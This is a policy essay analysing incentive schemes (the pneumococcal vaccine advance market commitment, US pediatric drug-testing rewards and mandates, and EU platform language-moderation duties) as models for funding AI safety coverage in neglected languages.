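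They chose vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. It still caused about 632,000 pneumonia deaths among people of all ages in 2023, according to Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026).

### The hold-up problem

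A vaccine maker spends much of its money before it sells the first dose. Once the factory exists, the company is better off accepting any price above the cost of making one more dose than leaving the factory idle. An aid agency that buys for poor countries knows this and can push the price down, often with public opinion on its side. The company foresees this pressure, so it builds a smaller factory or none at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

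Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, put the argument into a formal model. Without a commitment, a company that is the only supplier adds capacity until

P(Q) = c + κ/β

Here P(Q) is what the last dose is worth to the donor when yearly supply is Q, c is the cost of producing a dose, κ is the yearly cost of the capacity to make it, and β is the share of the gains from trade that the company wins in bargaining, between 0 and 1. A donor that owned the factory would add capacity until P(Q) = c + κ. The company builds less because it pays for all of the capacity but keeps only part of the gains.

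Suppose, with invented figures, that a dose costs $2 to produce plus $1 for the capacity to make it, and that the company gets half the gains. The company stops adding capacity when the last dose is worth $4, even though that dose costs only $3. If the value of the last dose starts at $6 and falls by $1 for every 50 million doses a year, the company builds capacity for 100 million doses a year, while the donor would have built capacity for 150 million.

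An AI developer could face the same problem with a large public buyer. Once the developer has paid for annotators and a test set in Hausa, a government ministry could offer to pay little more than the running costs.

### Why a subsidy per dose is not enough

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, who proposed advance market commitments in 2004, wanted donors to add a fixed subsidy to the price of each dose until a fund ran out. Kremer and colleagues later showed that this does nothing to increase the capacity of a single supplier. If the fund earns interest while it waits, the company's profit is

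π(Q) + βF

where π(Q) is its profit without the commitment and F is the size of the fund. The second term doesn't depend on Q, so the most profitable capacity is the same as before.

The pilot's figures illustrate the reason. At $3.50 a dose, its $1.5 billion fund subsidizes about 430 million doses. A company making 200 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in just over two years. A company making 50 million a year would take almost nine years, but it would still collect the whole fund, with interest for the delay, and would need a factory only a quarter of the size.

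The Economics Expert Group, a panel that advised on the design of the pilot, recommended tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. If the target is T doses a year and the company supplies Q, up to the target, its profit becomes

π(Q) + βF × Q/T

Each additional dose of yearly capacity now earns the company another βF/T. In the invented example, a target of 150 million doses and a fund yielding $150 million a year in interest would be enough to make the company build capacity for all 150 million.

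In *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011), Snyder, Begor and Berndt simulated the commitment with and without the share rule, using terms close to those of the pilot and a single manufacturer. In the simulation, removing the rule cut the manufacturer's supply from 200 million doses a year to 55 million and the net social benefit from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion.

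Competition might have the same effect as the share rule. In the simulation, three manufacturers without the rule also supplied 200 million doses, because each tried to claim more of the fund before the others did. But in the later formal model, where companies and donors bargain over prices, a temporary subsidy per dose adds no capacity no matter how many companies compete.

The share rule also has a weakness, which is that a manufacturer may not commit to supplying any vaccine when demand is uncertain. When Snyder and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that countries would want no vaccine, the manufacturer in their model made no commitment. Adding a guarantee to buy a small part of the supply in the first three years brought the commitment back to 200 million doses.

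Kremer and colleagues found that, in theory, the best design pays the company only if it delivers the full quantity specified. They compare this to the American government's 2020 contract with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Paying for the factory directly would be simpler, but the company could build a poor one or sell it for another use.

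Paying AI developers for each Hausa speaker they serve would resemble the vaccine commitment's per-dose subsidy. A developer could collect the payment for its existing chatbot without doing any more safety work.

### Close and distant targets

Kremer and Glennerster had in mind diseases such as malaria, for which no effective vaccine existed. Economists call such a vaccine technologically distant. A plain subsidy per dose can get a company to start research on one, because that decision depends on the total reward. But the company still won't build enough capacity if the research succeeds.

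It is hard to describe a product in a contract years before it exists. A company might deliver a vaccine that meets every written requirement but is of little use, for example because it is too awkward to administer. Giving the donor wide discretion to reject products would recreate the hold-up problem. And if the money can't be spent on anything else, the donor and the company could both gain if the donor approved a useless vaccine and they split the money.

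Kremer and colleagues want the country that receives the vaccine to pay a small part of the price, a copayment they call a "kill switch". A health ministry is unlikely to spend even 20 cents a dose on a vaccine it doesn't want, and the company gets no subsidy unless the ministry orders the vaccine.

With a technologically close product, the donor knows what it is buying, but the manufacturer knows far more about the costs. The Expert Group interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants, but could not narrow the range of plausible production costs much. A donor with so little cost information must offer a generous price or risk a refusal. With a technologically distant product, neither side knows the eventual cost, so a commitment can sometimes be cheaper for the donor even though it must also cover research.

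Political pressures favor choosing products that are already close to completion. *Advance Market Commitments*, a review of the pilot by Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), points out that companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and that politicians prefer results while they are still in office.

The pneumococcal vaccine the donors wanted was already close to completion. A vaccine against seven strains of the bacterium had been on sale in rich countries since 2000. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had a ten-strain version in late development, and Wyeth, which Pfizer soon bought, had a 13-strain version. Both covered additional strains that cause 12 to 25 percent of serious infections in poor countries. The donors mainly needed the companies to make enough doses.

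Safety coverage in Swahili would also be a close target because test sets and experienced annotators already exist, while coverage in a language with neither would be a distant target.

### The contract

Gavi, an alliance of governments, charities, vaccine makers and international agencies that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the pilot in 2009. Seventy-three countries were eligible. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the fund equal to

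$1.5 billion × (promised doses per year ÷ 200 million)

The target of 200 million doses a year was Gavi's forecast of the need. In March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year. This was 15 percent of the target, so each company could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million.

The companies received this money as an extra $3.50 on each of their first doses, which raised the price to $7.00. At that rate, $225 million lasts for about 64 million doses, or just over two years of full supply. If countries took every promised dose, the contract would bring in the following amounts:

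| Part of the contract | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the subsidy | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| After the subsidy runs out | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Ten years in total | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

The poorest countries paid $0.20 of the basic $3.50 price, and Gavi paid the rest. The companies had to supply up to the promised amount if countries asked for it, but Gavi did not have to buy it all. To share some of the risk, UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, guaranteed GSK a minimum order for three years, starting at 20 percent of the promised supply and falling by five percentage points a year.

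The $1.5 billion was a small part of the total cost. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if manufacturers met the full target for ten years, Gavi would need another $6.3 billion to pay its part of the basic price. The donors had not set that money aside, and whether Gavi could raise it was perhaps the manufacturers' largest uncertainty.

### The growth in vaccination

Supply to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. By 2016, 60 of them were using the vaccine. In 2018, nearly half of all young children in the 73 countries were receiving the full course, a larger share than in the rest of the world. India lowered the average because it started only in 2017, in just five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the program had immunized more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives by the time of their review. In 2020, the last year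 of the pilot, UNICEF bought 139 million doses through the program, 14 percent fewer than in 2019, as Precision Vaccinations (2021) reported.

These numbers show the benefit of the vaccine, which is much easier to establish than the benefit of the commitment. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life gained through vaccination cost about $83, very cheap by the usual standards of health spending. But Kremer and colleagues write that "we lack a valid counterfactual" for the commitment. Nobody knows when the vaccines would have reached poor countries without it, or at what price.

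They argue that the vaccine was so good that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption would justify the commitment. That is persuasive if the alternative was to do nothing. But the donors could have given Gavi the same $1.5 billion for ordinary purchases, and Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine. Snyder and colleagues admitted in 2011 that they could not separate the effect of the new kind of contract from that of more money.

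### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against severe diarrhea, is the best available guide to what would have happened without the advance market commitment. Gavi began paying for it at about the same time as pneumococcal vaccine, but without such a commitment. Kremer and colleagues divided each vaccine's coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide and tracked that ratio from the year the vaccine first went on sale anywhere.

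Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the slower pace of rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received pneumococcal vaccine by 2018, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, which suggests that its manufacturers expanded more slowly.

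Kremer and colleagues chose rotavirus vaccine as their comparison from six vaccines that international programs were introducing in those years. They ruled out three because the products were old, yellow fever vaccine because many rich countries don't use it, and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine because older children receive it. Those reasons are sensible, but they leave only one comparison, and Snyder and colleagues had warned that a change in funding priorities and early doubts about rotavirus vaccine's safety in developing countries may have delayed it.

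Rotavirus vaccine also had some purchase commitments. Market Bookshelf's *Retrospective Analysis of Volume Guarantees in the Pentavalent and Rotavirus Vaccine Markets* describes a deal that gave GSK a volume guarantee and advance payment for its version. If that deal sped up the rotavirus rollout, comparing the two vaccines makes the pneumococcal commitment look less effective than it was.

The choice of measure may have the opposite effect. The ratio rises when Gavi countries adopt a vaccine quickly, but also when other countries adopt it slowly. Stop Pneumonia's *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children* reports that countries without Gavi support still cite the high cost of pneumococcal vaccine as a reason for not introducing it. Part of the catch-up may therefore reflect slow adoption in middle-income countries that had to pay much more.

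All three economists disclose at the start of the review that they served on the Expert Group, and so helped design the scheme they were judging. Other evaluators have also found that the rollout was unusually fast. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, a mid-term study from 2015, found that coverage was three to four times what it had been at the same stage for rotavirus vaccine and for the vaccine against Hib, another cause of meningitis. It also warned against crediting the commitment alone, since WHO had already strongly recommended pneumococcal vaccine and other programs were promoting it.

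### Gavi's final evaluation

Gavi commissioned an independent final evaluation, which it published in French as *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). The evaluators interviewed 71 experts, reviewed more than 80 documents and compared the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout with those of the Hib, rotavirus and HPV vaccines.

The team found no evidence that the commitment sped up the development of new vaccines. Candidates progressed no faster after 2010 than before, and the manufacturers did not say that the pilot had spurred their research. One new vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified five years later than planned. The 73 countries make up only about 10 percent of the world market by value, so they may have had too little influence on research decisions. The commitment did encourage cheaper packaging. Pfizer and GSK both developed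 four-dose vials, which needed new formulations and clinical studies.

The evaluation calls the expansion of supply a success. Pfizer and GSK invested about $500 million in new capacity, although they had planned at least part of this before the launch. GSK's timing supports that caveat. It opened a $411 million plant in Singapore, which could make 300 million doses a year, soon after European regulators approved its vaccine in March 2009. It signed its first contract with Gavi a year after that approval. The donors' 2007 pledge may still have influenced the plant's size.

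Uptake was also a success, but for reasons the designers had not expected. Health ministries adopted the vaccine because pneumococcus killed many children, Gavi recommended the vaccine and doses were available. The designers had assumed that ministries would be persuaded by the contracts' guarantee of a low price and a steady supply for years, but few national officials knew much about the commitment. The evaluators think the commitment probably sped up adoption, partly by increasing supply, but that demand might well have been high anyway.

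Gavi and UNICEF persistently overestimated how much vaccine countries would order and how soon. Manufacturers paid to store unsold stock and lost confidence in the forecasts. Such errors matter more for an advance market commitment than for ordinary purchasing, because companies invest based on the promised demand. They may build less capacity next time, or charge more to cover the risk.

Gavi's English summary of the evaluation describes the pilot as "relatively ineffective at driving price competition". The designers had expected Serum to enter early and undercut Pfizer and GSK, but those two were the only suppliers until the very end. The subsidy gave them little reason to compete on price, because each company's share depended on how many doses it promised, and charging less did not increase it.

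The evaluators also criticize Gavi for never deciding whether supply or new research mattered more. Money reserved for future vaccines cannot be spent on more of the existing ones. Gavi held back part of the fund for later rounds, which may have helped persuade Serum to enter, though Serum also received substantial push funding. Kremer and colleagues suggest that offering the whole fund sooner could have protected more children in the early years.

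### The dispute over price

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by Doctors Without Borders (MSF), argues that the donors chose the wrong problem, because the vaccine already existed and poor countries lacked it because it was expensive. Of the $1.5 billion, $1.238 billion went to Pfizer and GSK. Serum was awarded $75 million in 2020. Years earlier, Serum's executive director had predicted that the big companies would take most of the money, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us".

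MSF also criticizes the pilot for shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and by MSF's account 26 million children were born without access to it. MSF blames initial forecasts that were too low, whereas the final evaluation found the forecasts too high. Both could be right if the first contracts were based on too low an estimate of early demand and later forecasts were too high, but the evaluation describes the forecasts as continuously too optimistic.

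The main complaint is that the companies were paid too much. They did not disclose their costs, so the donors had to set the price without knowing those costs. MSF believes that better information would have led to a maximum price below $3.50. The companies cut their prices only slightly over the following decade, to about $2.90, while Serum entered at a reported $2.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the cost of making a dose is the wrong standard for judging the price. The donors had to offer enough for the companies to take part, and a company might refuse a price above its production cost because it also has to pay for the factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. The vaccine's price was low compared with prices elsewhere, which were at least $12 a dose for poorer countries in the Americas and $137 for the US government.

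They add that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, because children die if the companies walk away. To test this, they asked when a donor should have offered $2 instead of $3.50. In their calculation, the lower price is better only if the risk that the companies refuse is below

f = 1.5h / (0.063 − 3.55h)

Here h is the number of years of healthy life that a dollar could buy in another health program. A dose of vaccine provides 0.063 such years. The lower price saves $1.50, and at that price a dose costs donors $3.55 in total, including the subsidy and delivery.

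If other programs need $1,638 to gain a year of healthy life, the donor should accept no more than a 1.5 percent risk of refusal. The acceptable risk rises to 5.4 percent at $500 and 25.4 percent at $150, so the case for paying $3.50 weakens quickly if the donor has other good uses for the money. At $83, the cost that Kremer and colleagues cite for pneumococcal vaccination itself, the acceptable risk is almost 90 percent, so donors who could have spent the savings on something equally effective should have bargained much harder.

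Figures in Snyder and colleagues' article also suggest that the terms were generous. The subsidy of $225 million for 30 million doses a year comes to $7.50 per dose of yearly capacity, while GSK's factory cost about $1.40 per dose. Even the $4 that Snyder and colleagues assumed in their simulation, to allow for weaker bargaining power in richer markets, is well below the subsidy. The difference is not all profit, because the companies had other costs to recover, including research and the risk of unsold doses.

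Kremer and colleagues concede part of MSF's case. Both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, although one probably had much higher costs than the other. So at least one would probably have taken part for less than $3.50 from the start.

Countries that become too rich for Gavi's support must pay for the vaccine themselves, and some may struggle to afford it. The existing contracts with manufacturers run until 2029. Prices after that will depend largely on whether Serum and any later entrants offer the competition that the pilot failed to produce.

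## Rewards and requirements for testing medicines in children

The vaccine commitment helped families get a product they couldn't get before. With medicines for children, the problem was often that children were already taking drugs nobody had tested in them. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug to a child even if its maker has studied it only in adults. Before 1997, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no information specific to children on their labels, according to the FDA. Children may need a different dose, and some drugs that help adults don't work in children. But a company that was already selling a drug had little to gain from testing it in children, just as an AI developer has little to gain from testing its chatbot in Hausa if people already use it in that language.

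Congress first offered companies a reward for testing drugs in children and later added a requirement. The FDA has run both for more than 20 years, long enough to compare them.

### The two laws

In 1994, the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data on children but did not require new studies, and few companies started any. Congress therefore created a reward in 1997 and renewed it in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002. The FDA sends a company a written request that specifies the disease, the number and design of the studies, and how many children to enroll. The company can decline, but if it completes the studies, it gets six more months without generic competition for every use of the drug, including uses in adults. It gets this extension even if the drug turns out to be useless in children.

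In 1998, the FDA required companies to submit data on children with their applications for new drugs, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency had no authority to do so. Congress gave it that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The law applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. The company must add the results of its studies in children to the label, whatever they show. Congress made both laws permanent in 2012.

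The FDA can waive or defer the required studies, according to *Pediatric Research* by GAO, Congress's audit office. A waiver cancels the requirement, for instance when a disease is rare in children. A deferral lets the company sell the drug to adults first and study it in children later. Drugs with orphan designation for a rare disease are exempt, except for some cancer drugs.

Liu, Hwang and Kesselheim examined 323 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2021. About half were exempt from testing in children, and only 10 percent had completed such tests before approval, according to Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024). The orphan exemption gives companies another reason, besides the tax credit, to divide common diseases into rare ones, because it saves them the cost of studies in children. A 2024 bill would have ended the exemption, and Liu and colleagues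 thought this might increase testing, according to AJMC (2024). Congress left the exemption in place when it amended the law in 2026.

### What six months of exclusivity is worth

Critics called the reward a windfall. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, examined nine drugs from different areas of medicine whose makers had submitted studies between 2002 and 2004. They estimated the cost of the trials from the final study reports, and the value of the extra six months from sales data. In simplified form, the company's net return is

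0.7 × (0.5 × S/2 ÷ 1.08^y − C)

Here S is the drug's yearly US sales after discounts, y is the number of years until the extension begins, and C is the cost of the studies. The calculation assumes that the company keeps half of each dollar of sales after production, marketing and distribution costs, pays 30 percent in tax, and discounts future income at 8 percent a year. The work done for children affects only C, while S depends on everyone who takes the drug, most of whom are usually adults.

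The studies for one drug cost a median of $12.3 million. At that cost and with a three-year wait, a company breaks even if annual sales of the drug are about $62 million. If annual sales are $1 billion, the company makes about $130 million from the same studies.

| Drug for | Yearly US sales | Net return from six months | Net return from three months | Result for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $3,985 million | $508 million | $251 million | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
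| Depression and anxiety | $2,738 million | $242 million | $104 million | Not shown to work; warning about suicidal behavior |
| Type 2 diabetes | $1,863 million | $134 million | $64 million | Too little data to recommend it |
| High blood pressure | $292 million | $41 million | $15 million | New information on dosing |
| Bacterial infections | $45 million | −$9 million | −$11 million | Approved from 3 months of age, but not recommended for meningitis |

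The acid reflux studies were among the cheapest of the nine sets, and their net return was 74 times their cost. Funding those trials directly would have cost a government about $10 million. Instead, patients and insurers waited six months longer for cheaper generic versions.

High-selling drugs were overrepresented among the nine. Five sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 percent of the 59 drugs in the program during those years. The median drug among the 59 sold $181 million a year, which would bring a net return of about $14 million at the median study cost. Li and colleagues also left out the cost of animal studies and of making liquid or chewable versions for children, so some companies may have barely broken even.

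Some critics wanted to cut the reward from six months to three. Li and colleagues warned that companies might then stop studying less profitable drugs, such as those for infections and high blood pressure. Their own figures only partly support this. Eight of the nine drugs, including the blood pressure drug, would still have made money with three months, while the antibiotic lost money even with six. But companies have to decide before they know the final cost or future sales, so a smaller expected profit could still deter some of them.

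Later studies also found large returns. Sinha and colleagues studied 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012, after 141 trials with 20,240 children, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants* reports that the trials cost a median of $36.4 million, apparently per drug, and that the median net return was $176 million. Sinha and colleagues suggested that policymakers consider funding such studies directly. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* reports that the extra months brought in about $1.2 billion in revenue for four cancer drugs, while the trials cost $156 million. Only one of the four gained approval for use in children.

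### Which drugs companies chose to study

The reward grows with a drug's total sales, so a company earns the most by studying its best-sellers, even if few children need them. It earns little from studying a drug that matters mainly to children, because the market for that drug is small.

*Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy* (Olson and Yin, 2018) found that drugs with larger sales were more likely to be studied in children, but found little evidence that a drug's medical importance to children made any difference. An earlier version, *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, measured importance by how common the relevant diseases were among children. (Nina Yin, the coauthor, is not the economist who evaluated the Orphan Drug Act.)

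The FDA chooses which studies to request, so in principle it could have corrected this bias. But the earlier version found that its requests also favored high-revenue drugs. The FDA may have chosen requests it expected companies to accept. Figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that by 2007 companies had earned the extension for only about 40 percent of the drugs for which the FDA had requested studies, though some studies were probably still under way.

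Companies also prioritized older drugs whose patents had less than five years left. The extension starts only when a drug's protection ends, so a company that tests a new drug early pays for the trials years before it collects the reward. If it waits, it also finds out whether the drug sells well enough to justify the trials. Meanwhile, doctors prescribe the drug to children without the trial results for most of its patent life.

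In at least one case, the reward seems to have gone to a company for a study it had already finished. A 2001 Wall Street Journal article, cited in *Pediatric Exclusivity Provision of 1997* (2017), reported that Eli Lilly gained $831 million from six more months of exclusivity for the antidepressant Prozac. The company had completed the study in 1995, two years before Congress created the reward. The article also criticized studies of drugs for conditions that were uncommon in children, such as adult-onset diabetes.

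The extension is worth nothing for a drug that already has generic competitors, so Congress had the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for studies of such drugs. This push funding has supported a modest amount of work. FDA's *Update on success of law that encourages studies of off-patent drugs* reports that it has funded 40 trials with more than 8,000 children and led to 11 label changes.

Li and colleagues cite government data showing that most participating drugs sold less than $200 million a year. This is compatible with Olson and Yin's result, because drugs with low sales greatly outnumber best-sellers and can make up most of the program even if companies are less likely to study each one.

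A reward tied to an AI developer's main market would be similarly uneven. Suppose, with invented figures, that covering a neglected language costs $1 million, and that a government offers a tax credit of 0.1 percent of the developer's total revenue for each language covered. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would receive $20 million per language. One with $200 million could claim only $200,000 and would probably decline. The large developer would receive the same amount for any language, so it would have reason to start with the cheapest language to cover rather than the one whose speakers face the most danger.

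### Late and missing studies

The requirement applies whether or not a drug sells well, but companies often comply late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023 while their makers still owed studies in children. Of the 338 studies owed, 222 were due by the end of 2024. Companies completed 24.3 percent of these by the original deadline. The FDA extended the deadline for 56.8 percent, by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92 percent of the studies but had finished about 60 percent.

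The original deadlines were already generous, averaging 5.6 years after approval. Newborns were eligible for the fewest studies, 18 percent compared with 79 percent for adolescents, although newborns' bodies differ most from those of adults.

Unfavorable results took longer to reach doctors. The label changed an average of 8.3 years after the drug first went on sale when the studies showed a lack of safety or benefit, compared with 5.7 years when they led to approval for children. Companies have a motive to delay unfavorable results, but some of these trials may also have been harder to run. The FDA's public records do not include the reasons for delays.

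Two other studies found similar problems, and compliance does not seem to have improved much. Hwang and colleagues found that companies had completed 33.8 percent of the required studies for new drugs and new uses that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2014, after a median of 6.8 years (Medical Xpress, *Few mandatory pediatric postmarketing studies completed*, 2018). Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the drugs approved from 2015 to 2021 and subject to the requirement still had unfinished studies after a median of 5.6 years (Craven, *Study finds a majority of new drug approvals subject to PREA requirements*, 2024).

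Until 2026, a company that was late with a required pediatric study faced little risk of punishment. The FDA could send it a letter, wait 45 days for an answer and publish both. It could also ask a court to stop sales or seize the drug, but it could not impose fines or withdraw the drug's approval. Withdrawal would have harmed adults who relied on the drug. Hwang and colleagues, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Big Pharma Neglecting ‘Required’ Pediatric Studies*, knew of only 31 letters and no enforcement proceedings or financial penalties. In 2016, Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Study Compliance Could Face Scrutiny In PDUFA Renewal* reported that it was still unclear whether publishing the letters worked.

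Deferral weakens the regulator's leverage, because a company has the strongest reason to finish its studies while it is waiting for permission to sell. Deferral would suit AI models even less, because a developer may replace a model within a year. A safety test due five years after release would then cover a model that hardly anyone still used.

### Label changes under each law

The clearest direct comparison comes from FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021*, which counts label changes under each law from late September 2007. The totals are:

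| | Reward only | Requirement only | Both laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All label changes | 77 | 479 | 138 |
| Extended use to younger patients | 32 (42%) | 406 (85%) | 106 (77%) |
| Safety and effectiveness not established in children | 39 (51%) | 39 (8%) | 32 (23%) |

The requirement alone produced more than six times as many labeling changes as the reward alone. The requirement covers far more products because it applies automatically, while a company can earn the reward only if the FDA requests studies and the company agrees. The figures count changes rather than drugs, and FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* explains that one product may have several as researchers move from older children to younger ones.

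The reward was more important at first. It had led to 118 label changes by the time of the Congressional Research Service's 2007 report. The later slowdown probably happened because companies had already studied many of the older best-sellers and new drugs came under the requirement. Where both laws applied, a company may have earned six months of exclusivity partly for work it already had to do.

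Half of the label changes under the reward alone included a statement that the drug's safety and effectiveness in children had not been established, compared with 8 percent under the requirement alone. Companies collect the reward whatever the result, so they have no financial reason to hold back a negative study. The requirement offers no such reward for finishing a study, and McGonigle and colleagues' data suggest that some unfavorable results had yet to reach the labels. The two laws also cover different kinds of drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

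Negative results can be as useful to doctors as new approvals. Of the 59 drugs submitted for the reward from 2002 to 2004, 12 proved ineffective in children, nine got new safety information and five got new dosing instructions (some had more than one change). FDA advisers recommended a warning about suicidal thinking in children on antidepressants, and most of the evidence behind that recommendation came from studies that companies had done for the reward.

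The evidence that the reward led to additional studies is fairly strong. The FDA tried encouragement alone in 1994 and got almost nothing, whereas the reward program generated more than 300 studies in its first decade. The Prozac case shows that some payments were unnecessary, and the returns on best-selling drugs show that many others were far larger than needed. The requirement covered more drugs without this expense, but it left many children waiting years for the results.

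### The 2026 amendments

Congress strengthened the requirement on February 3, 2026, in the same spending law that renewed the vouchers for rare pediatric diseases. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) explains that the FDA can now seek penalties, including fines and imprisonment, if a company has shown "a lack of due diligence" in completing its studies. The agency must first send a letter, allow 45 days for a reply and consider the company's explanation. It still cannot withdraw a drug's approval for this reason, and it cannot seek these penalties over a drug that is no longer on the market.

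In the House-passed version, the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, the penalties apply only to failures at least 180 days after enactment, which means from August 2026. It is too early to know whether they will speed up the studies. The FDA's reports to Congress must now list every penalty and settlement, so outsiders can see whether the agency uses its new power. The House bill also authorized $25 million a year through 2028 for the NIH studies.

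Since August 2020, the FDA has also been able to require studies in children of a new adult cancer drug if the drug acts on a molecule that matters in a childhood cancer, even when the two cancers differ. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act* reports that, for applications submitted from 2029, the agency will also be able to require tests of some drug combinations.

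The European Union's new pharmaceutical law, which the European Parliament approved in November 2026, similarly tightens the rules for waivers by giving more weight to how a drug works, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Most of its provisions will apply from December 2028. A company should then find it harder to avoid studies merely because the adult disease does not occur in children.

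Heavier penalties also give companies more reason to look for ways to avoid the required studies. Karst, a lawyer who has followed these laws for decades, points out that the studies can cost more than a drug earns, and that the requirement does not apply to generics. A company could therefore seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, ask the FDA to withdraw the original approval, and keep selling the product under the same brand name without doing the studies. Karst knows of no company that has done this, and the FDA has not decided whether it would allow it.

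## Language duties on online platforms

Content moderation is probably the closest existing work to safety coverage, because moderators and filters have to recognize threats, slurs and scams in each language. Like AI developers, platforms have commercial reasons to neglect this work where users bring in little money, and Facebook's record in Myanmar is the best-known example. Under European Union law, the largest platforms must publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, but there is no minimum. This duty is weaker than the one the FDA can impose on drug companies, which it can require to study their drugs in children.

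### Facebook in Myanmar

A SIM card in Myanmar cost more than $200 until 2013, when two foreign phone companies entered the market. The price then fell to as little as $2, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). By 2016, nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and for many people Facebook was the internet. About 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook by late 2018, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

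In 2014, Facebook's only content reviewer who spoke Burmese was a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Nobody at an outsourced review center in Manila spoke Burmese. A person who worked there told Reuters that reviewers would say they didn't understand a post and leave the problem to Facebook.

Between March and December 2014, Matt Schissler warned Facebook officials that people in Myanmar were using fake accounts to spread rumors and hate speech. Reuters found that he and other activists sent examples, including a Burmese page whose name called for genocide against Muslims. Facebook removed that page.

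Software could not make up for the missing staff. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a nonstandard way of encoding Burmese letters that Facebook's systems had trouble reading. The company therefore relied on users to report hate speech, but it did not translate its reporting menus into Burmese until April and May 2018, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. Until then, users had to complain in English. By the time the menus were translated, some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had fled the country.

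A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Myanmar's military and security forces had committed serious crimes under international law. The use of Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims and Rohingya featured prominently in its report, according to a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*. Nobody has measured how much of the violence the posts caused, or how much of it additional reviewers could have prevented.

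Facebook also paid BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, to assess its role in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people there. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on Facebook's behalf that "we weren't doing enough" before 2018. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls BSR's assessment "anodyne" and suggests that the press took it for a confession partly because of Warofka's statement.

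Facebook then acted quickly. It had about 60 contractors reviewing posts in Kuala Lumpur in mid-2018 and 99 native speakers by November. It also set up a product team for Myanmar, began removing misinformation that could lead to imminent violence, and stopped offering Zawgyi to new users as an interface language. In the third quarter of 2018, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. Its own systems and staff had found 63 percent of these before any user reported them, up from 13 percent in late 2017. Detection improved, but the percentage covers only the posts Facebook acted on and does not measure how many it missed.

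Facebook could have afforded the 99 reviewers much earlier. At $50,000 each per year, which is probably too high, they would cost about $5 million, or 0.03 percent of the company's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion. Facebook hired them after international condemnation and questions from the US Senate, several years after its service had spread across the country.

### What the EU requires

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 42, these platforms must publish every six months the number of people who moderate content in each of the EU's 24 official languages, along with their qualifications and training. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

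Article 42 sets no minimum number of moderators or minimum accuracy for filters. The Act separately requires these platforms to carry out yearly assessments of the risks they create and to reduce those risks, so a regulator could in principle treat missing language skills as a failure to reduce a risk.

The largest platforms published their first reports in late 2023. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) compared six companies and found that only Google, Meta and TikTok had reported on all 24 official EU languages. X and LinkedIn each covered 11, and neither listed anyone for Danish. LinkedIn explained that its website supported only 12 of the languages. Snapchat published an untitled chart of "language support" that did not mention moderation.

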